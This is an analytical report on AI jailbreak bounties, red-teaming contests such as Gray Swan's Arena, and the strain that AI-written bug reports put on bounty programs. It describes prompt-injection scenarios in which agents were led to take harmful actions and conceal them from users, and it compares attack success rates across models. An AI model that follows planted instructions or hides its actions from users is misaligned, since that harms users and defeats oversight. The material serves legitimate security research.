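OpenAI began its own series with the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on 17 July 2025. The target was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a new chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts.

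OpenAI's definition is narrower than Anthropic's, which allows testers to adapt their strategy a little for each question. It is easier to check, since OpenAI can paste in the prompt and see whether it works. But it also excludes an attacker who gets every question answered with a method that needs a few adjustments.

| Round | Target | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
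| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 5 | $25,000 |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | A predefined set | $50,000 |

For the second round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger the company's moderation. OpenAI opened the bounty after releasing the product in both 2025 rounds, as OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) acknowledges for GPT-5. Anthropic had tested some of its safeguards before release, which left more time to fix whatever people found.

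OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. Fewer questions make the challenge easier to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each answer, and the answers are independent, it has an 11% chance of getting every answer when there are ten questions and a 33% chance when there are five. The rounds would therefore be difficult to compare even with full results.

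On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward, including for testers still working on GPT-5.5. The new terms no longer limit the reward to the first universal jailbreak, which should encourage people to keep looking after someone else has won.

In its announcements, OpenAI does not report how many people took part in earlier rounds, how long they worked, or whether anyone won. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone did. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had found a universal jailbreak, or because somebody had and the company wanted to find more. Anthropic has published enough for outsiders to question its conclusions, but OpenAI has not done so for its biology bounties.

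### What does a test that finds nothing show?

If a company reports that testers spent 1,000 hours on its model and found no universal jailbreak, the result supports a much weaker claim than "finding one takes more than 1,000 hours."

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance is 5% when λT is about 3, so if testers find none in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T. After 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the limit is about one every 330 hours. If the true rate were that high, another 1,000 hours of testing would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

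For the 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest design, the limit is about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. For the private test, leaving out the software error, it is about one every 1,600 hours, based on the researchers' best estimate of the time spent. The public demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours, a rate well below that limit. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the demonstration system, a 4,720-hour test would have had a 28% chance of finding nothing, so luck alone could explain why only the public test found a universal jailbreak.

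The assumptions behind these limits are unrealistic, and most of the errors make a system look safer than it is. The biggest problem is the assumption that a tester's chance of success is the same every hour. The four winning entrants in the demonstration needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each, and they spent much of that time learning how the classifiers reacted. A thousand hours of testing may therefore have almost no chance of success if 1,000 people each try for an hour, but a good chance if 20 people each work for 50 hours. The average active tester in the private test spent about 26 hours, less than the fastest winner needed in the demonstration.

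Counting serious attempts makes more sense. If 20 capable people each work for 50 hours and all fail, a determined attacker with similar skills could still have up to about a 14% chance of success (the 95% upper limit).

Many testers also begin with the same well-known tricks, so the hundredth person to try one adds little information. A thousand hours of such work may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent hours, and the true limit would be correspondingly higher. The reported total may also be too high, because Anthropic estimates it partly from testers' own accounts of their time.

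Bounty participants may not represent the attackers a company should worry about most. In the bounty for the third design in Anthropic's series, participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers used the classifiers' scores to refine their attacks, and that working with them over a long period uncovered more complex flaws. These testers had help that a criminal would lack, but an hour of their work was clearly not equivalent to an hour of an average bounty hunter's.

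Some testers may also withhold what they find, because a universal jailbreak could be worth more to a criminal buyer than to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would watch black markets for signs of such sales. The pass mark also hides near misses. A jailbreak that gets answers to only seven of the eight questions doesn't count as universal, even if those seven cover everything a particular attacker needs.

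Other features of the tests make a system look easier to break than it would be in practice. Testers learn from a grader whether an answer is good enough, and they are allowed to keep attacking after the classifiers have blocked them hundreds of times. An attacker without expert knowledge has neither advantage. For an amateur working alone, the limit of one find every 330 hours is probably too pessimistic. But one skilled person can post a universal jailbreak online, and everyone else can copy it in minutes.

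When no one finds a universal jailbreak, a company could make that result far more informative by publishing how long each tester worked and how close the best ones came. Sharma and colleagues did part of this by publishing how many questions each report answered. Ten people who each worked for 100 hours and never got past two questions would be much better evidence of a strong safeguard than 1,000 people who gave up after an hour.

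## What have open prize competitions measured?

Unlike a bug bounty, an open prize competition runs between fixed dates, and the organisers usually hide which developer made which model. They score most attacks automatically and rank participants on a public leaderboard. They also keep the failed attempts, so they can estimate how often attacks succeed, which isn't possible with a bounty because it shows only the successes that people choose to report. Researchers and developers can use the collected attacks to test and train later models.

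The education site Learn Prompting ran HackAPrompt, an early large competition, in 2023. Participants had to make one of three language models print a fixed phrase, so a program could judge each answer. They submitted more than 600,000 prompts.

Other organisers changed parts of this format. Microsoft's contest, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, tested prompt injections against specific defences, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). The paper on the resulting dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), explains that people had proposed many defences but had rarely tested them against attackers who adapt. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 on Kaggle, a data science competition site, for previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download. Expert judges assessed written entries, much as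 at DEF CON in 2024. Entrants could run the model on their own computers, so nobody could count their failed attempts. The contest could therefore find flaws but not measure a success rate.

The contests with the most published numbers take place on the Arena, a site owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh. In its first contest, in September and October 2024, 631 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, recalled that people often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but someone could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

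### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight developers. In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had a job, some rules and simulated tools, and participants had to make it break a specified rule. One agent was a medical clerk that had to keep other patients' records private. Another sold insulin, and participants had to get it to charge at least ten times the legal maximum. They could chat with the agent directly or, in some scenarios, plant a prompt injection in data that it would read.

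The UK government's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed. The prizes totaled $171,800. An AI system judged the attacks first, and the institute's staff reviewed appeals.

Gray Swan (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, a rate of about 3.5%. Participants succeeded against every model in every scenario, but some models took much more work to break than others.

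| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, with longer reasoning | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

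Larger models were not consistently harder to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks on GPT-4.5 succeeded slightly more often. Longer reasoning helped Claude a little but did not help o3-mini. Newer models also showed limited progress. The developer seems to have mattered more, since Anthropic's four models, including the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, all finished in the top five.

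Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one try per scenario, and most approached 100% with ten tries. Every replayed attack had already worked on some model, so these figures indicate what an attacker with a library of proven attacks could do, not how often a new attack would work.

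### A contest in hidden instructions

Gray Swan's next large study covered only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for 13 models. The 464 participants competed for $40,000. In each scenario, they could plant text in one place, such as an email, a file or a web page, that the agent would read while working for a user.

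In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. For example, an agent sorting someone's emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program usually checked the action, and an AI judge scored the agent's final answer for concealment. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers had 271,588 chats (single attempts), 67,634 submissions (attempts participants asked the system to judge) and 8,648 successes.

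Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of chats) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Much of that difference came from scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, where Gemini's rate was 16.2%. Across all models, agents that used tools for tasks like shopping or finance were the most vulnerable (4.8%) and coding agents the least (2.5%). The researchers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they think this realism may partly explain the lower rate. If so, the more artificial scenarios may overstate how vulnerable agents are in real use.

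Dziemian and colleagues again found no clear link between capability and robustness. Models that scored higher on a set of difficult science questions tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. Still, capability is a poor guide to any one model's robustness, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%.

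Within a developer's own range, the more capable model was often the safer one. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), and less often against Sonnet 4.5 than against Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). There is also some evidence that newer models resisted attacks better. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison put the older model at a disadvantage because some of the attacks had originally succeeded against it, but these made up at most 14% of the set. Even if all of them worked again, excluding them would only lower the older model's rate to about 36%.

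The replays also tested every model on much the same set of attacks, which the contest could not do. Opus 4.5 was still the hardest to attack, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Gemini was no longer the easiest. Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. An attack that works on the strongest model is therefore much more useful to an attacker than another that works on a weak one.

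### How the denominator changes the result

The same contest supports very different headlines.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many chats produced a counted success? | 8,648 of 271,588 | 3.2% |
| How many submissions succeeded? | 8,648 of 67,634 | 12.8% |
| In how many scenarios did anyone beat Claude Opus 4.5? | 13 of 37 | 35% |
| In how many scenarios did anyone beat Gemini 2.5 Pro? | 37 of 37 | 100% |
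| How many models did someone beat? | 13 of 13 | 100% |

The 12.8% figure has the same weakness as the acceptance rates at DEF CON in 2023, because participants chose which attacks to submit after seeing the agent's response. They submitted only a quarter of their chats.

Dividing by chats avoids that problem, so 3.2% is the better figure for comparing models within the contest. But like the results of the jailbreak bounties, it depends on the participants' skill and persistence. It can also miss successes, since a successful chat that nobody submitted is counted in the total but not as a success.

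The share of scenarios that someone beat is a more useful measure of whether a determined attacker can get in, which neither rate shows. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario, and nobody beat 24 of the 37 scenarios. If the attempts were spread evenly and each had the same 0.5% chance of success, we would expect only about seven scenarios to remain unbeaten. Opus was therefore very hard to attack in most scenarios and considerably easier in the rest, a difference that the 0.5% average doesn't show.

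The gap between the two models also depends on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met them in only 24% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. For a user who has lost money, a theft the agent admits to may be almost as bad as one it hides. Without the concealment requirement, the gap shrinks from about 17-fold to about eightfold.

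Reported success rates for the 2025 contest also vary. Successes made up 3.5% of attempts, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for prompt injections and 12.7% overall. All three are above 3.5%, so they can't be shares of all 1.8 million attempts. The paper defines the rate as successes divided by user sessions but does not reconcile the figures. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan's Andy Zou cites one violation every 25 chats and a 100% success rate for the same contest. The 100% means that every model eventually failed, though readers could easily think it means that every attack worked.

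### What the rules reward

Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants would not concentrate on famous models or those reputed to be weak. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, each participant saw a different set of invented names, and the model selected by default was effectively random. Most models drew 130 to 160 participants. The researchers found no clear relationship between the number of people who attacked a model and the attack success rate, which makes the differences between models more credible.

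Participants could still learn which models were weak and return to them. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 12,000 on Opus 4.5. In the 2025 contest, the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the most attempts even though they were the hardest to beat. The prizes probably explain this, because the main leaderboard counted how many different combinations of model and scenario each person had beaten, so someone who had beaten an easy model had to move on to a harder one. The top five people all finished with 924, apparently the maximum, and speed decided their order.

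Other prizes went to newcomers and to people who were the first to beat a particular combination, had large numbers of successes, or caught a model refusing a harmless request. The fourth-place finisher earned the most, $9,262. Only 161 people won anything, and the top ten shared about $53,700, almost a third of the money.

That worked out to less than $3 per successful attack, and under $5 in the later contest. OpenAI's safety bounty pays at least $250 per accepted report. A contest is a much cheaper way to collect attacks, but many of them are variations on one idea. One participant's template accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer separate flaws. Contestants also had little reason to explain a failure or suggest a repair, which the DEF CON judges had paid for in 2024.

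Immediate feedback lets people improve an attack quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considers this adaptation the main advantage over a fixed list of test attacks, because real attackers also adapt (*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from both kinds of testing for Beam, a model from the developer Reflection AI. A single fixed form of prompt injection succeeded in 3.1% of runs on one test and 3.6% on another. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded in most prompt injection scenarios. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the fixed tests alone would have made the model look much more secure.

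Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition knew more than real attackers usually do. They could read the user's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The researchers also switched off most models' extended reasoning and asked developers to turn off any safeguard classifiers, so the models lacked some of the protection that customers might have.

For these reasons, the researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over everyone who took part, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than the average beginner. Luck also played a part, because the system tested each attack only once. Many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same models.

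### The Arena in 2026

Gray Swan made the prompt injection contest recurring, with further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. New scenarios and models keep the contest current, but they make it harder to tell whether a change in the results comes from the models or the tasks.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises the "largest-ever prize pool", which is true only of the company's own contests, since OpenAI's Kaggle contest had offered more. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the targets were production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. That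 should make the results more relevant to real products than results from a contest that left out some safeguards.

Fredrikson told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena had been a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models, but that setting up an attack on an agent now takes much more technical skill. The pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. Gray Swan added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become fairly competent. But if the pool keeps shrinking, a lower success rate could mean that fewer capable people are trying.

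Another contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that, of the 24 models tested, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). The highest rate was nearly 40 times the lowest, compared with about four times in the spring of 2025. The contests used different tasks and models, so this is only weak evidence that the best-defended models are now further ahead of the rest. Since September 2024, the Arena has held 19 challenges, tested 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

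### When tested companies pay for the contest

Sponsors provide prize money and sometimes unreleased models. But the contest also ranks their products, and some of them are Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan tests models for developers before release, and it promotes those tests in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* by saying that findings from the Arena feed into every one. It therefore has a commercial reason to keep developers happy, as well as a reason to produce findings they can't get on their own.

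Developers also helped shape the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Anthropic, whose model came first, proposed the contest and commented on its design. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta worked with Gray Swan on the scenarios. The paper does not list Google, whose model came last, among these collaborators.

Sponsorship probably does not explain the ranking. Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did badly in the replays despite Amazon's involvement, and Claude models had already led the 2025 contest, whose main sponsor was a government body. Participants couldn't see which model they were attacking, and software checked most of the harmful actions. British and American government institutes also commented on the scoring. Sponsors can more easily influence which kinds of failure a contest looks for and what the public learns afterwards than the ranking itself.

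When Gray Swan published its results in May 2025, it withheld the names of seven of the 22 models at the developers' request. The attack success rates for those seven ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%, in the middle of the table. Google DeepMind, which co-sponsored the contest, and Amazon both had models in it, but neither company's name appears in the table, so at least some of the seven must have been theirs. Keeping the names secret may have been reasonable in exchange for access to unreleased models, but it made the table much less useful to someone choosing which model to build on.

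The attack data may be the most valuable thing sponsors receive. Sponsors of the 2025 contest got the full set of attacks and could use it to test their next models. This is one of the clearest ways a contest could make AI safer, but it also gives sponsors an advantage in later rounds, because a model trained on Arena attacks may do better against Arena participants than against other attackers.

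After the later contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open models. The British and American institutes received all the attacks. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they had failed on every closed model. Publishing the others could have helped criminals, but withholding them leaves independent researchers unable to check most of the successes or find out whether developers have fixed the flaws behind them.

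## How has AI changed HackerOne and other bounty platforms?

Unlike Gray Swan, which built its business around AI, HackerOne and Bugcrowd were already a decade old when ChatGPT appeared. They sell companies access to a pool of willing testers, staff to sort the reports, a way to pay testers in other countries, and the legal terms for the work.

AI brought the platforms new customers, because companies with AI products needed people to test them. AI also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Most of the strain falls on triage, because somebody has to work out which reports are real.

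### Red teaming as a product

HackerOne hosted Twitter's bias contest in 2021 and later turned AI testing into a paid service. *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne* (Rice, Sherrets and Prins), written soon after the October 2023 US executive order on AI, describes the service. The customer hires a team of 15 to 25 testers for 15 to 60 days instead of leaving an offer open indefinitely. HackerOne selects people with varied backgrounds and agrees with the customer on the AI system's purpose and safeguards and where people will use it. Testers must be adults who consent to seeing offensive material. Most exercises are private, which makes them external rather than public red teaming.

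Testers earn a fixed fee, plus rewards for achieving specific results. Bug bounties don't include a fixed fee, so someone who works only for bounties has good reason to abandon a difficult target after a few hours. The fee lets testers keep trying and record what failed, which helps the customer judge how hard the system is to break.

By the time of the article, more than 90 of the platform's over 750 specialists in testing AI had taken part in these exercises. In one exercise, 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. HackerOne did not name the customer or explain what counted as valid, so outsiders can't tell whether the later findings were new problems or variations on the early ones. In another example, a tester got past protections meant to stop an image generator from drawing swastikas. Rice and colleagues write that the model is now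 "far more resilient" against this, but they give no success rates from before and after the repair.

A few customers kept their exercises running indefinitely, and HackerOne recommends combining an ongoing exercise with a standing bounty. Anthropic's universal jailbreak program on HackerOne also runs continuously with selected testers, but it pays only for results.

Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's public bounties, has much the same business as HackerOne. Both companies work for the organisation whose system people are testing.

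Mozilla's 0DIN, which started in 2024, buys reports of flaws in other companies' AI models, including jailbreaks. It passes them to the developers and sells security information to its own customers. This is closer to what iDefense did with software flaws in the early 2000s than to a typical bounty platform. A tester may get paid for a jailbreak that the developer's own bounty excludes. But 0DIN can't repair another company's model, so the developer may leave the flaw unfixed even after 0DIN pays for the report.

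### HackerOne's numbers

HackerOne publishes more figures on this market than most of its competitors, but those figures also make the services it sells look necessary. The table combines figures from an October 2025 press release, HackerOne (2025), and the company's latest annual research report, HackerOne (2026).

| Measure | Period | Number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with AI in scope | 2025 | 1,121 | Up 270% in a year |
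| Valid reports of AI flaws | 2025 | Not given | Up 210% in a year |
| Valid reports of prompt injection | 2025 | Not given | Up 540% in a year |
| Bounties paid | Probably July 2024 to June 2025 | $81 million | Up 13% in a year |
| Valid reports of all kinds | July 2025 to June 2026 | 92,194 | Not given |
| Bounties paid | July 2025 to June 2026 | $89.1 million | Up 10% in a year |
| Valid reports of AI flaws | 2026 | Not given | Up 222% in two years |
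| Valid reports still open | 2026 | Not given | Up 131% since 2024 |

The press release gives no dates for the $81 million. The next report covers a year starting in July 2025, so the $81 million is probably for the twelve months before that.

HackerOne reported 1,121 programs with AI in scope, a 270% increase, which implies about 303 the year before. The definition is looser than the press release suggests. In *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, an article on HackerOne's site, Williams writes that the count includes any program that listed AI in its scope or received a valid AI report. Some of the companies counted may therefore never have invited anyone to test their AI.

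HackerOne gave only percentages for AI flaws. A 540% increase in prompt injection reports could mean a rise from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400. It also doesn't show whether AI systems were getting worse. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that "AI vulnerabilities increased by more than 200%", but the company had counted reports, which also increase when more people look for flaws. The number of programs with AI in scope grew 3.7-fold that year, while AI reports grew only 3.1-fold, so the average such program received about 16% fewer AI reports than before.

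The 2026 figure suggests that growth then almost stopped. Reports rose 210% in the first year and 222% over two years, so they rose only about 4% in the second year, assuming HackerOne measured both periods in the same way. HackerOne presents the 222% as evidence that AI is creating new places to attack, next to a link to its red-teaming service, and doesn't mention the slowdown. The same report gives increases of 557% for leaks of system prompts (a developer's hidden instructions to a model) and 455% for misinformation. Some companies evidently now accept reports of false answers, which few vendors did in Piao and colleagues' study. But without base numbers, the 455% increase might be a rise from two reports to 11.

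HackerOne also credited its programs with avoiding $3 billion in breach losses in 2025. It calculated that figure with its own formula, which can't be checked against actual losses because the breaches didn't happen.

The most interesting figures concern repairs, and they cover flaws of every kind. HackerOne's customers cut their average time to resolve a report from 135 days to 62, yet the number of valid reports still open more than doubled. When a queue is stable, its length equals the rate at which new items arrive multiplied by the average time each one waits:

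- open reports = new valid reports per day × average days open

New reports would have to arrive about five times as fast for the number of open reports to grow to 2.31 times its old level while the wait fell to 46% of its old length. That seems unlikely, since bounty payments rose by only about a quarter over the same two years, but this is a rough check because the queue isn't stable. More likely, the average wait covers only resolved reports. A company that fixes easy flaws within a week and leaves difficult ones for years can shorten its average wait while its backlog grows.

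### Testers with AI, and AI as the tester

By 2025, 70% of the testers HackerOne surveyed were using AI tools in their work. Some had built autonomous agents, or "hackbots", that look for flaws and write the reports. Williams reports that HackerOne received more than 1,100 submissions from these agents during the period its 2025 report covered, about half of which were valid. HackerOne changed its leaderboard to include the agents.

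Of the valid submissions, 78% concerned cross-site scripting, a common website flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. These flaws follow familiar patterns, and an agent can often confirm that the code ran before it sends a report, which probably explains much of the high success rate. Companies can therefore look for the same flaws themselves. Google's own agent, PageBreak, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web apps, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). If companies run such agents before outsiders do, bounty programs will have fewer easy flaws left to pay for.

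Williams's conclusion that the most serious discoveries still came from people was reasonable for 2025, but the division of labour between people and AI has since become less clear. The three researchers who got into OpenAI's internal code repository in July 2026 decided what to investigate, and Claude models did much of the detailed searching. They reached the repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

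Many people who use AI to write reports don't check the results. Williams describes reports written entirely by AI as polished but technically shallow, and says that triage teams can identify them quickly. The experience of open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, suggests that identifying them is not quick. Security managers told HackerOne that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. Disproving a false one may take less time, but somebody still has to follow the argument until they find the error.

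Bounties attract such reports because the sender can profit even if most are invalid. Suppose a valid report earns $500, an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, and one in 100 is valid. The sender spends $100 and earns $500. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 100 hours to learn about one flaw. When people had to write reports themselves, sending 99 bad ones to get one reward was a poor use of their time.

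### Why curl stopped paying

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's bounty on 31 January 2026, almost seven years after it began. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blames the rewards for tempting people to invent flaws "in bad faith". Curl will no longer help testers claim rewards from other organisations either, and it threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time.

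Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, and he did not object to AI as such. Banning it would have lost those reports and been hard to enforce. Removing the bounty lets people use any tools they like but makes it pointless to send a hundred guesses in the hope of one reward. However, an honest tester who spends weeks on curl now earns nothing for it.

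At the same time, the project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. Less than a month later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called the move a mistake and announced that curl was returning to HackerOne. The project had decided it could do without the bounty but still wanted HackerOne's system for handling reports.

Curl's rewards had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs. HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the fund on 27 March. Curl had complained about invented flaws, but HackerOne (2026) wrote that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the person who found the flaw and 20% to the project, the same split that Jay Satiro and curl received in 2023. That split made sense when finding flaws was harder than repairing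 them. If AI makes finding them easier, more of the money should go to the people who repair them.

As a result, Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost its only source of funding for rewards. It still accepts reports through HackerOne, but as a volunteer project it has no budget of its own to pay for them, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

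### Google's pause

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program has covered the free software that Google releases, such as the Go programming language, since August 2022. It paid between $100 and $31,337 per report, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

In March 2026, Google warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real programming errors that had little effect on security or were in code that could never run. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain less serious flaws. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) presented the change as a ban on AI-generated reports, but the rule it quoted only required better evidence.

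The stricter rules evidently weren't enough. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's rules page now states that "as of October 1, 2026, we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities". Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It did not publish how many it received or how many were valid, so its experience can't be compared directly with HackerOne's, where about half of the autonomous agents' reports were valid. The people who build such agents may check their reports more carefully than people who paste a chatbot's answer into a form.

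The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google will still process reports it received before October, and it still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, which let attackers tamper with how the software is built or distributed. Its separate bounties for AI and cloud products also continue. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Real flaws may be straining Google too. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, said that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI had found inside and outside the company, and that this was affecting Android fixes. GrapheneOS depends on those fixes, so it has reason to pay attention, but it can't see Google's full workload.

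Google still paid outside testers a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. For Android and Chrome, it now prefers short reports that contain little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. Its own AI tools can write the explanation, and a long explanation is no longer evidence that the sender understands the problem.

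### Who may still send a report?

A working demonstration is harder to fake than an explanation, but someone still has to run it. Several programs have therefore started to screen the people who submit reports as well as the reports.

Node.js received over 30 vulnerability reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, which was more than its security team could handle. The project began requiring a minimum score on HackerOne's Signal, which measures the quality of a tester's past reports. At first, newcomers with no score could still send a limited number of reports. From 19 February, they could no longer report through HackerOne and had to contact the project's security staff on Slack instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

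One program can do this without much harm, because newcomers can earn a score elsewhere. If most programs did it, newcomers would have few places to earn one.

GitHub has kept its public bounty open but tightened the rules. Its 2026 post *Raising the bar* said that AI and other tools had made it easier to start looking for flaws, and that submissions across the industry had grown significantly. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted work, but a person must check each report and include a working demonstration. Low-risk findings may earn merchandise instead of money. In July, *Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026) announced a permanent VIP program for the best testers, with higher pay and faster replies. The public bounty now pays fixed amounts, from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and has its own reputation requirement.

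According to Cassell, a tester needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low to enter the VIP program, so it is possible to qualify without finding anything serious. At the public rates, seven low-severity findings would earn $1,750 and one critical finding $10,000. This makes the program more open than an invitation list, but testers must first satisfy the public bounty's reputation rule.

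Cutting rewards can also drive away useful testers. Williams writes that among HackerOne programs that reduced their payments, 73% then received fewer valid reports and half received fewer critical ones. The cuts may not be the cause, since a company may lower its rewards because testers have already found most of the flaws. HackerOne also gave no figures for similar programs that kept their rewards the same.

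OpenAI's November 2026 changes include higher pay for good reports and short campaigns, with their own prize money, for newly launched features. The campaigns make the standing bounty a little more like HackerOne's timed exercises. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, in which engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test repairs.

AI could also take over some of the triage. HackerOne gives qualifying open-source projects free access to a version of its platform with AI-assisted sorting. This would help a lot if the software rejected false reports without discarding real ones, but HackerOne's announcement didn't include error rates. Testers also need someone to appeal to when an AI system rejects a valid report. In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 111 security managers, only 10% of organisations had formal rules on who is responsible when AI gets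 a security decision wrong.

### From bounty hunters to contractors

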